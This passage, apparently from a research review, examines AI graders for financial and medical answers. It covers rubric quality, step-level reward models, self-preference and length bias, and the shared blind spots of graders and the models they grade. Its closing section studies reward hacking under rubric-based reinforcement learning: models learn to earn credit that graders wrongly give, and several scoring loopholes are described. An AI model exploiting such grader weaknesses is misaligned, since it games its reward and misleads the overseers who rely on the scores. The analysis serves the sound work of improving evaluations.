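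Researchers can check a rubric by asking other experts to review it. In PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. This kind of review catches bad criteria but may miss absent ones, since reviewers judge the criteria they are given. Good criteria are hard to draft, and reviewers for ProfBench marked 41.4% of the specialists' criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

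A total score can also differ from a professional's judgment of whether the work is usable. In FrontierFinance, Claude Opus 4.6's ten workbooks earned an average of 62% of the available points, but the reviewers thought six of them would take longer to fix than to rebuild from scratch. The reviewers' judgment matters more to a firm deciding whether to use the model, and a training reward based on the points would not include it.

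Some financial training loops already use later market results as rewards. These results do not depend on any analyst's opinion, but a single result is weak evidence of whether the analysis behind it was good. Suppose a sound method picks shares that beat the market by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points across picks. If results are normally distributed, a pick would still lose to the market about 43% of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 280 independent picks for an 80% chance of distinguishing the method from luck at the usual 5% significance level. The true number would be higher because real picks are not independent. A change in interest rates, for example, can move hundreds of share prices at once.

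Waiting for results is also too slow for a training loop that needs a reward within minutes. Developers can use past cases instead, but a model may remember from its original training how a company's shares performed. GAUGE's cap on using later information applies only to what appears in the workbook, so it cannot detect what a model remembers.

Market results can expose a mistake that most professionals share. If analysts overestimate growth during a boom, ranges based on their workbooks will include those overestimates, and a grader that uses the ranges will reward them.

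## Graders built for financial work

Researchers have adapted graders to financial work by training them, giving them professional tools and having experts write guidance for them. *Fin-PRM* describes the training approach in the most detail. Its grader, also called Fin-PRM, scores each step of an answer to a finance exam question and the answer as a whole.

### Scoring the reasoning step by step

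The questions come from CFLUE, a Chinese benchmark of multiple-choice finance questions with expert-written explanations. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated reasoning traces for them, and the researchers kept 3,000. To select questions where reasoning mattered, they chose ones that a smaller model got right when it reasoned first but wrong when it answered immediately.

Each step in a trace receives three scores between 0 and 1:

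- Importance (I): another model continues the reasoning from that step eight times, and the score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer.
- Quality (Q): Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model, rates how logical and useful the step is.
- Accuracy (A): the same large model answers two yes-or-no questions, and the score is the average. One is whether the step leads validly toward the known answer. The other is whether its claims fit the definitions in the expert's explanation.

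The researchers combine the three scores in a weighted average and label the step good if the result is above 0.5:

step score = (e^I × I + e^Q × Q + e^A × A) / (e^I + e^Q + e^A)

This formula gives the most weight to whichever score is highest. Suppose none of the eight continuations reaches the right answer, but the large model rates the step 0.9 for quality and passes it on one of the two accuracy checks. The step passes with a score of 0.59 under the formula, whereas it would fail with a plain average of 0.47. The researchers describe this weighting as more robust than fixed weights, but it makes the labels more lenient, since the result is never below the plain average.

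The score for the whole answer is simpler:

answer score = correctness (1 or 0) + 1.5 × coverage

Coverage is the share of the relevant financial concepts that the answer uses, and an answer is labeled good if its total exceeds 1.25. A correct answer needs to cover only a little over a sixth of the concepts. But a wrong answer that covers more than five-sixths of them is also labeled good, even though the researchers added the score partly to prevent reward hacking. A threshold of 1.5 would have kept every wrong answer from being labeled good. The flaw may have affected few labels, because DeepSeek-R1 was only occasionally wrong.

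The researchers then fine-tuned a small Qwen model to predict both kinds of label. In a published example, the task is to name the type of bank business that earns fees but creates no assets or liabilities on the balance sheet. The step that compared the four options and found the right one ("intermediary business") scored 0.77, while two later steps that only rechecked the conclusion scored 0.84. The higher scores may be a side effect of the importance score, since nearly every continuation will be correct once the answer is in the text. A model rewarded for its average step score could learn to keep rechecking.

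### What Fin-PRM improved

The researchers first used Fin-PRM to choose training examples. A model wrote several attempts at each question, Fin-PRM picked the 1,000 best, and the researchers fine-tuned a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on them.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on CFLUE |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 43.8% |
| 1,000 chosen by a mathematics grader (7 billion parameters) | 56.5% |
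| 1,000 chosen by a mathematics grader (72 billion parameters) | 57.1% |
| 1,000 chosen by Fin-PRM | 58.2% |

Using any trained grader produced most of the gain. Fin-PRM's 1.1-point lead over the larger mathematics grader is small enough to be due to chance.

Specialization mattered more when the grader picked the best of 16 answers to a question. Fin-PRM was about five percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among the answers, while the smaller mathematics grader was less accurate than the vote.

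The difference was also clear in a training loop. The researchers used GRPO with six attempts per question and this reward:

reward = 0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × (average step score + whole-answer score)

The trained model reached 70.5% on CFLUE and 62.8% on FinQA, another set of financial questions. The researchers report a gain of 3.3 points over training that rewarded only correct answers. When the smaller mathematics grader supplied the scores instead, accuracy dropped late in training. That grader had been nearly as good as Fin-PRM at a one-time selection of examples from a fixed set of answers, but this did not predict how well it would work when supplying scores during training.

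If both of Fin-PRM's scores run from 0 to 1, the reward can still be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one, because the grader's scores add up to one point and a correct answer adds only half a point. A wrong answer with grader scores totalling 1.6 would receive 0.8, while a correct answer with scores totalling 0.4 would receive 0.7. The training run lasted only about 100 steps, which may have been too short for the trained model to exploit this.

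These results show that Fin-PRM can help a model pass finance exams, but the researchers did not have analysts check its verdicts, so we can't tell from the study whether analysts would agree with it. Its labels came mostly from other language models, combined with answer keys and the experts' explanations. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company develops the Qwen models used throughout the study.

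### Training on human scores

No published finance grader appears to have been developed like PrecepTron, which learned from the scores of practising physicians and was then compared with them. The closest is the grader in *FIRE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which was also built from Qwen3-32B. It was fine-tuned on human annotators' scores for answers about tasks such as assessing credit risk and handling insurance claims. Experts had revised the rubrics, but the study does not describe the annotators as analysts.

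The annotators mostly gave scores of 3, 4 or 5 out of 5. To get more low-scoring examples, the researchers added answers that several language models had scored alike. The grader may therefore have learned partly from other models what a bad answer looks like, which is a weakness if it is used to catch bad answers.

On 330 test answers, the fine-tuned grader's score differed from the annotators' by 0.755 points on average. The best of nine general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro, was off by 0.814. The lead is small, and three-quarters of a point is a large average error on a five-point scale, especially because the test included only answers on which the annotators had agreed completely. Zhang and colleagues give no result for Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much training on the human scores helped.

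Several of the study's researchers work at Du Xiaoman, a Chinese financial technology company, and they used the grader to score the company's own model, XuanYuan 4.0. The model came first on FIRE's practical questions with 79.1%, ahead of GPT 5.2 with 77.5%. The company's grader marked two-thirds of those questions.

Graders can also be trained on human preferences. *PandaAI* (2026) trains a grader for quantitative finance on users' choices between pairs of responses, but users may not choose the response an analyst would judge better.

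### Opening the spreadsheet

Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf, a grader for investment-banking work, by giving a general-purpose model access to the files it has to grade, without fine-tuning it. They tested it on BankerVerifierBench, which they created from the bankers' 2,464 verdicts on 24 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the work for half of the tasks and GLM-5 for the other half.

The two bankers who judged each criterion agreed 92.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. This agreement is far closer than Lu and colleagues found between analysts' own valuations, probably because many criteria state the expected figure, such as a company value within 5% of $102.1 billion. Bankers can check such a figure even if they would have estimated it differently.

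Because most criteria were met, the main measure is F1 on the unmet ones:

unmet F1 = 2 × faults caught / (2 × faults caught + false passes + wrong rejections)

A grader that rejects everything scores 0.504, so a score of 0.6 would be less impressive than it sounds.

Gandalf works on a copy of the original files after the AI has finished, because extracted text loses a workbook's formulas, layout settings and links between sheets. The model inside Gandalf receives the task and the criteria, then selects which files to open and what code to run. For example, it can check that a revenue forecast feeds into a valuation by tracing the formulas from one sheet to the other. It cannot change the original work. For each criterion, it returns a verdict, its reasoning and the evidence it checked.

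The researchers compared Gandalf with three other graders, all using Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model.

| Grader | What it examines | Wrong verdicts | Model fees for all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The original files, with steps chosen for each criterion | 9.2% | $10 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the files | 10.3% | $47 |
| AutoRubric | A log of the AI's actions, without the files | 11.1% | $81 |
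| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, through a fixed workflow | 18.5% | $53 |

These results are weak evidence that opening the files makes a grader more accurate. AutoRubric never sees the files but made only slightly more errors than Gandalf, probably because the log includes the commands that built the workbook. Agent-as-a-Judge reads the files and did worst. Gandalf was wrong 15.4% of the time and AutoRubric 14.1% on criteria that require tracing a figure from one part of the work to another, where file access should help most.

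Gandalf had a much clearer advantage with GPT-5.4, where its unmet F1 was 0.892, compared with 0.765 for Archipelago. It was also the cheapest of the four graders in the table, partly because it can open a file once and check many criteria. AutoRubric sends the whole log again for every criterion. With GPT-5.4, a single task cost $189, so the researchers stopped that test.

### Which way the errors run

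Changing the model inside Gandalf affected the direction of its errors more than its overall score. The percentages below are calculated from the error counts that Dücker and colleagues published.

| Model inside Gandalf | Unmet F1 | Unmet criteria it passed | Met criteria it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 2.7% | 16.3% |

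GPT-6.1-Sol has the lowest F1 in the table but by far the fewest false passes. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf approved about one in seven of the criteria the bankers had marked unmet.

Dücker and colleagues argue that false passes could teach a model to produce faulty work, while wrong rejections would only slow its learning. The second claim seems too optimistic for GRPO, because wrongly marking down a good valuation raises the relative scores of the worse ones in its group. A strict grader is probably still the safer choice, but its mistakes could also teach the model to produce worse work.

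The benchmark contains only one attempt at each task, so it cannot show how well Gandalf would rank several attempts at the same valuation in a GRPO loop.

### Tools and guidance tested separately

In a separate experiment, the researchers removed Gandalf's written guide to banking conventions, its market-data tools, or both. Unmet F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

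With the guide, Gandalf marked 2.2 percentage points more criteria as unmet, so it caught more faults but also rejected more good work. The tools may have added little because the AI being graded had already saved much of the market data alongside its work, and many criteria stated the expected figure. The bankers who wrote the rubrics had already supplied most of the expertise, so guidance and tools might matter more with vaguer criteria. Gandalf could open the files in every version, so the experiment did not test the value of file access.

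Results from RewardKit, a similar grader another team developed at about the same time, support this reading. With GPT-5.4-Mini, RewardKit's unmet F1 was 0.885 with its standard inputs and 0.884 after the researchers added the guide, tools and other material. It matched Gandalf's accuracy with three of four models and cost 24% to 44% less with all four.

The researchers work at Handshake AI, which released both Gandalf and the benchmark, so they had an interest in the outcome. The comparison with RewardKit makes their results more credible, since that rival did about as well for less money.

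### Turning guidance into rubrics

If most of the expertise is in the rubric, someone has to write a rubric for every question, and in finance the next company filing can make it out of date. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), experts write general guidance once, and language models write the individual rubrics. The guidance covers, for example, acceptable evidence, calculations and how to divide the points. Experts also screened a bank of 200 common research tasks, for which models had drafted 1,224 general criteria.

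When a new question arrives, a model separates the type of task from the details, such as the company and the period, and looks for a matching task in the bank. The writer, GPT-5.6 Sol, then researches the expected answers. It may use only sources published by a set cutoff date, and it must support each figure with a source or a calculation. It also sets how far an answer may differ from each figure.

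Software checks the draft against fixed rules. For example, it rejects sources from after the cutoff and makes sure that no item earns points twice. The reviewer, Claude Opus 5, comes from a different model family. It reopens the sources, repeats the calculations and sends any errors back to the writer. Another review covers the whole rubric and can move points between criteria, but the results the question asks for must keep more than half of the points. If the draft still fails, a person steps in.

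One question asked for two debt ratios for the shopping company QVC. The draft gave 25 points to each ratio and 25 to their shared denominator. The final review raised each ratio to 30 points and cut the denominator to 15.

FinAutoRubric only writes the rubrics, and other models apply them. Lee and colleagues compared its rubrics with experts' rubrics by having three general-purpose graders use both to score the same answers to questions from three finance benchmarks. The generated rubrics included 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria with the same expected value, more than the rubrics from any of the five other automatic methods.

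The rank correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.51 to 0.68, which means that, ignoring ties, the rubrics put roughly 75% to 84% of pairs of answers in the same order. The scores differed by an average of 19 to 22 points out of 100. The answers came from eight models, and several attempts by one trained model would probably be harder to rank.

Reviewing the drafts helped more than the task bank did. On one benchmark, the share of matched criteria fell from 61% to 42% without the reviews and to 56% without the bank. The experts' guidance still shaped the writer's work in both cases, so the experiment did not test how the system would do without any expert input.

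### Three analysts compare the rubrics

Three in-house analysts compared the generated rubrics with the experts' rubrics for 45 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert's in 21, and called the other seven ties. Each analyst preferred the generated rubrics overall.

But all three analysts gave the same verdict on only 23 of the 45 questions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.03, barely above chance, which exaggerates their disagreement because they chose the generated rubric so often that pairs would have agreed about 65.5% of the time by chance. Pairs actually agreed 66.7% of the time on average. Gwet's AC1, which handles lopsided verdicts differently, was 0.60.

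The analysts also wanted different things from a rubric. One objected to points for inputs and intermediate calculations. The other wanted credit for each step, so that an answer with a single mistake would not lose the points for the rest. On the 15 questions from BigFinanceBench, whose expert rubrics score every step, the first analyst always preferred the generated rubric, while the second chose it only six times. These preferences could lead to different models, one rewarded for correct conclusions and the other for showing its work.

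All three analysts objected to some of the same faults. One question was mostly about how a company's share price reacted to a new chief executive, but the generated rubric gave half the points for the executive's name and start date.

The review was not fully independent. LinqAlpha, which employs many of the researchers, developed the system, and the in-house analysts may share the preferences reflected in the system's guidance. Other co-authors work at financial firms that could use such a system, including BlackRock, J.P. Morgan Chase, Fidelity Investments and Blackstone. Two of the analysts also used an AI assistant to check figures, and one of them used it to help word the explanations.

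Lee and colleagues did not use the rubrics as training rewards. Time could be an obstacle, since the writer may work for up to an hour on each question and the reviewers for up to 50 minutes. The *Rubrics as Rewards* medical set has 20,000 questions, and producing rubrics for that many could take nearly 37,000 hours of running time. However, many rubrics could be written in parallel, and each could be used to grade every attempt at its question.

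Three of the experts' 45 rubrics contained a factual error. One stated that 2024 revenue had fallen in two of Intel's divisions, when it had grown in both.

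## Errors graders make on finished answers

An agreement figure shows how often a grader differs from experts but not why. Researchers have looked for the causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the grading model or the question paired with an answer. Nearly all of this work is in medicine, but finance has similar problems, as with the grader that overscored AI-built workbooks in *FrontierFinance*.

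### Preference for a model's own answers

A model that ranks its own answers highly may simply write good answers. To separate the two explanations, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the grader. They took 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, had eight models answer each one, and had the same eight models rank all the answers from best to worst. The graders saw the answers in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

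self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. The average positions in this table follow from the win rates that Ansari and colleagues published.

| Model | Position it gave its own answers | Position the others gave them | Self-preference | Difference in rubric score (0–5 scale) |
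|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5's moderate result could hardly have been higher, because the other graders already placed its answers second on average. The measure also can't show whether Claude Opus 5 was wrong to put its own answers first. If they really were the best, the other graders were wrong. Nobody can say yet, because the physicians' review of the answers is unfinished.

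Hiding the models' names did not prevent self-preference in the main test. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Removing the rubric for 100 questions left it at 1.26. The graders therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it cites. Self-preference was about half as large, 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the models ranked conversations with simulated patients.

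Separate verdicts on each criterion should leave less room for a general preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on HealthBench with 12 graders. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated:

ratio = share wrongly passed in the grader's own answers / share wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers

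A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at 1.54. Six graders were clearly above 1 and four were clearly below, including both Llama models. Compared with how they graded other models, GPT-5 raised its own HealthBench score by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals and communication than on those about accuracy, which is a concern for cases like the feverish ten-week-old.

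The standard in this test was a majority vote of five graders, not physicians' verdicts. GPT-5 was not one of the five, so some of its "wrong" passes may have been right. Pombal and colleagues avoided that problem by using programming tasks, where software determines whether the code works. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as other models' failing code. Part of the gap arose because its failures were harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands, and zero in the easiest. GPT-5 made few grading errors on these tasks, and they were heavily concentrated in its own work.

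Buckley and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic self-preference when they tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four of their clinical tasks. The result applies to these three general-purpose graders, not to the fine-tuned PrecepTron.

The measurement method probably explains part of the difference. Buckley and colleagues had graders score answers against a rubric, while Ansari and colleagues' main measure came from ranking eight answers side by side. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in direct comparisons than in rubric verdicts. The last column of the table also shows that scores can fail to reveal self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other graders did, presumably because it scored all answers harshly, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Many of Buckley and colleagues' cases also had a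 known diagnosis, which leaves less room for style to affect the grade.

Some of the reported self-preference may not be real. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that tests can confuse self-preference with other experimental effects, and estimate that accounting for one of these effects could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. The safest reading is that self-preference exists but depends heavily on the model and the grading format, so developers have to test for it in the grader they plan to use.

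Using several graders from different families helps reduce self-preference, a grader's tendency to favor its own model's answers. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on simple writing instructions, a majority vote of five models reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. In a GRPO loop, a fixed bonus for answers from the grader's own model would do no harm, but a preference for a certain style could, since some answers in a group will have more of that style than others.

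### Length and style

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after they adjusted for which model wrote it. That alone doesn't prove a bias toward length, because a longer answer may contain more useful advice.

*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 71 human experts as graders. The models gave higher scores to longer answers and to those with more varied vocabulary, but the experts did not. To separate length from usefulness, the researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions, and only the long answers kept their high scores. The researchers also directly altered the activity inside a grader and concluded that wordiness was a major cause of the models' preference for AI-written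 answers.

A rubric written for the question should prevent the worst of these errors, since a reply about back pain cannot meet a criterion that asks for urgent care for a newborn. It protects less against padding in a reply that is on topic. Stronger graders were less biased towards longer answers, and towards answers in a particular position, but still had both biases in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026).

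Not every study finds a length effect. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* reports only weak correlations between length and score, although the study did not vary length separately. Its GPT-4 grader gave high accuracy scores to well-organized answers with serious mistakes, such as a wrong account of how a disease is inherited. It also marked down cautious or clumsy wording more than clinicians did.

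Graders may also prefer AI-written text in general. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models with clinical experts at a German university hospital. When the experts compared a human-written discharge summary with an AI-written one, they chose the human-written one 84.6% of the time and the AI-written one 7.4% of the time, and called the rest ties. gpt-oss-120b, one of the graders best aligned with the experts, chose the AI-written one 33.7% of the time. It also gave nearly all of the AI-written report summaries higher scores for succinctness than the experts did, by an average of 1.3 points on a five-point scale.

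A Qwen model wrote the AI summaries and was also one of the graders, but other graders favoured those summaries more strongly than it did. Pakull and colleagues therefore attribute most of this preference to features that AI-written texts share. MedGemma, the only grader in the study with medical training, had the strongest preference for AI-written summaries.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

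A grader can also reach the same verdict as a clinician but base it on a different fault. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, using answers to patients' questions that were marked complete or incomplete by clinicians or according to clinicians' criteria. An answer was incomplete if it left out something important, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

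In one case, the clinician and the grader both marked an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy as incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader marked the answer down for omitting advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. The matching ratings count as a success in an agreement score, but a developer who revised the answer to satisfy the grader would leave out the warning the clinician wanted.

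When the grader and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, the grader identified the clinician's main concern only 24.6% of the time. Their reasons overlapped partly in 45.2% of cases and not at all in 30.2%. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, which matched the reasons, was also one of the study's three graders.

The graders were also poor at judging whether an answer was complete. DeLucia and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a grader scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the graders' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the graders would have saved them almost no work.

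When a grader missed an omission, its explanation didn't mention the problem in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the grading method. When a grader wrongly called an answer incomplete, it had usually required something the clinician considered inessential. Graders that were given scored examples identified more omissions but often dismissed them as unimportant, and AUC hardly improved.

OpenBioLLM, which has extra medical training, did no better than the general-purpose models, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.59. That training didn't cover grading, so the result isn't evidence against graders like PrecepTron that learn from clinicians' scores. The study also used modest models by late-2026 standards, and on HealthBench the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying physicians' criteria. Stronger graders might do better, but to test this, their developers would need to compare reasons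 as well as verdicts.

### Graders that rarely abstain

Experts sometimes decline to judge an answer because the question is outside their expertise. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested whether model graders do the same. Their benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 exam-style questions with five AI answers to each. Ten physicians and nine model graders could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain.

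On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.694, while individual physicians agreed with the consensus of the other nine at a kappa of 0.709. This comparison is fairer than most because it measures both the grader and the physicians against a consensus.

Physicians and model graders differed in what they did when unsure. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders closest to the physicians, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. Two small models abstained on 4% to 6% of answers, but they were the least accurate graders and did not clearly abstain more often on hard questions.

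The kappas don't measure whether a grader abstains when it should, because Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of the calculation. Guessing where a physician would abstain lowers a grader's kappa only if the other physicians reach a consensus against the guess. Some of the difference between how often physicians and language models abstain may be justified, since a neurologist has good reason to skip a question about skin disease and a language model has no specialty. But a grader that never abstains doesn't show developers which verdicts to send to an expert.

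*Fine-grained evaluation of a domain-specific Q&A dataset* found something similar when graders and human experts rated medical questions. The experts used one category to mark the limits of the field, but the graders rarely chose it. Graders in both studies had such an option, so adding "unsure" to a grader's instructions may not be enough to get the grader to use it.

### False passes and wrong rejections

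In *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) used DeepSeek R1 to grade answers about electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They gave the grader the text each question came from. A cardiologist who reviewed 20 of its verdicts found errors in the less dangerous direction.

The cardiologist confirmed all 13 answers that the grader had accepted. Of the seven it had rejected, the cardiologist judged three correct, one partly correct and three incorrect. The study reports that the expert accepted "nearly 50%" of the rejected answers, which is only three answers. The 13 confirmations are also limited evidence that the grader's acceptances are reliable, since 13 correct answers in a row would not be very surprising even if one in five of the answers it accepts were wrong.

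Pakull and colleagues' larger test shows how hard it is to reduce missed mistakes and false alarms at the same time. Their graders looked for mistakes in letters to cancer patients. The most sensitive grader, a version of Qwen3-235B with detailed rules, missed 10% of the major and critical errors that clinicians had marked (confidence interval 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. A version of the model that reasons before answering, given the same rules, was right more often when it flagged an error, but it missed 38% of the serious errors, and MedGemma missed 87%.

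Mental-health advice may be especially difficult to grade. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* describes an earlier study in which general-purpose graders agreed very little with human raters, and suggests that the study's ten-point scale and broad criteria may have been the cause. The graders that assessed replies to users with signs of psychosis used narrower criteria and did much better.

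Averaging several graders' scores does not always correct their errors. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes a grader for psychological safety, argues that disagreements between graders on safety follow patterns and do not simply cancel out. If one grader's scores for the most dangerous replies are far from the others', they distort the average where accuracy matters most.

### Blind spots that models share

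In their review of 49 studies, Li and colleagues warn of "shared ignorance", which would make a grader's mistakes overlap with those of the model it grades. The grader would then pass the errors they have in common. Its mistakes might be manageable if they were unrelated to the model's.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 100 wrong. The grader would also get 100 wrong answering the same questions itself, and it passes answers that match its own and rejects the rest. Assume that when both models get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will overlap on about 10 questions, so the grader will pass about 10 wrong answers and reject about 90 correct ones. If their mistakes overlap on 60 questions, it will pass 60 wrong answers and reject 40 correct ones. The grader agrees with an expert 90% of the time in both cases, but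 it passes about six times as many wrong answers in the second.

Kappa would show some of this, falling from about 0.59 to 0.39, but only if experts had marked the answers. Comparing the grader with another language model could make the grader look more accurate than it is, because the second model may make the same factual errors.

The best direct evidence comes from GPT-5's failing code, because software had established that the code was wrong. The evidence in medicine is less direct. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five graders passed their own answers more often than graders from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Graders also favored answers from other models in their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. Either shared false beliefs or a shared style would produce these preferences.

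Combining graders did not help much. The best five-model vote in MedQADE had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers chose that combination using the same questions they scored it on. Models in Rouillard and colleagues' jury made some of the same severe errors, which also suggests that combining graders helps little, though one of those shared errors came from missing information rather than a shared belief.

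Giving a grader the correct answer may not always fix its false belief. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that grading became unreliable when the reference answer contradicted what the grader had learned in training. Retrieval could therefore be less effective when a grader needs it most, such as when a clinical guideline has recently changed.

Other results fit the argument less well. Shared blind spots should make graders too lenient, yet several medical graders were harsher than clinicians, and the clear mistakes in the heart study were all wrong rejections. In Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench test, the Llama models were less likely to pass their own failures than unrelated models' failures. Graders' average error in points was slightly smaller on items where experts were unanimous. Pakull and colleagues report that graders' scores diverged most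 from experts' on those items, but their measure is also strictest there.

Graders probably share blind spots with the models they grade, but nobody has shown how many false passes this causes in medicine or finance. A direct test would check whether a grader passes more wrong answers on questions it gets wrong itself. MedQADE has the data for this because physicians marked answers from five models that also served as graders.

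## What happens when a model is trained against its grader

A grader's measured accuracy may no longer hold once a model trains on its scores, because training favours the answers that the grader overrates.

Suppose 1% of a model's replies to parents contain a reassuring phrase that makes the grader pass them when a doctor would not, and the grader marks all other replies correctly. The grader's accuracy is then 99%. If each round of training multiplied the odds of such a reply by 1.5, these replies would make up 37% of the total after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. The grader's accuracy would then be 3%, even though the grader had not changed.

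*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grader's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the grader's scores does little harm in a GRPO loop, and neither does a bias that is the same for every answer. A bias that varies between answers is more dangerous, because the model can raise its score by writing more of what the grader overrates. The paper defines reward hacking as growth in this bias during training. The X-ray reports that repeated their findings to score higher on GREEN were an example.

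### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured this growth directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked answers to 300 test questions, but its marks were not used in training.

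Before training, the two graders did not look very different. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%. Compared with medical experts on a separate set of answers, the weak grader had a macro F1 of 0.763 and the strong one 0.802. A developer who saw only the second comparison might reasonably have chosen the cheaper model. *Rubrics as Rewards*, another Scale AI study, also used GPT-4o-mini as its grader.

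To track the damage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

For example, the reply to the man with chest pressure might gain credit for telling him to get emergency care (10 points) and not to drive himself (3 points). If the whole panel rejects the first credit, the exploitation rate is 10/13, or 77%.

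With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

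The 65% is the share of new credits that were wrong, not of all credits. Real improvements become rarer as training goes on, so false credits could make up a growing share of new credits even if their number stayed constant. The panel's score for the model trained with the weak grader still rose overall, from 25% of the available points to a peak of 38% at step 250, before slipping to 36%. The weak grader's scores kept rising, so a developer watching only those would have had no reason to stop training.

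Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers graded separately with GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern. The weak-grader model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. The strong-grader model reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training grader had wrongly given credit in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The published descriptions leave out the medical content, but replies to the parent of the feverish ten-week-old could contain all three main types:

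- Partial matches (36.0%). A criterion requires the reply to explain that the baby's age makes the fever urgent and to tell the parent to call a doctor now. The reply only explains the risk, but the grader passes it.
- Implied content (34.6%). A criterion requires the reply to state that this fever is urgent. The reply says that young babies have immature immune systems, and the grader infers the rest.
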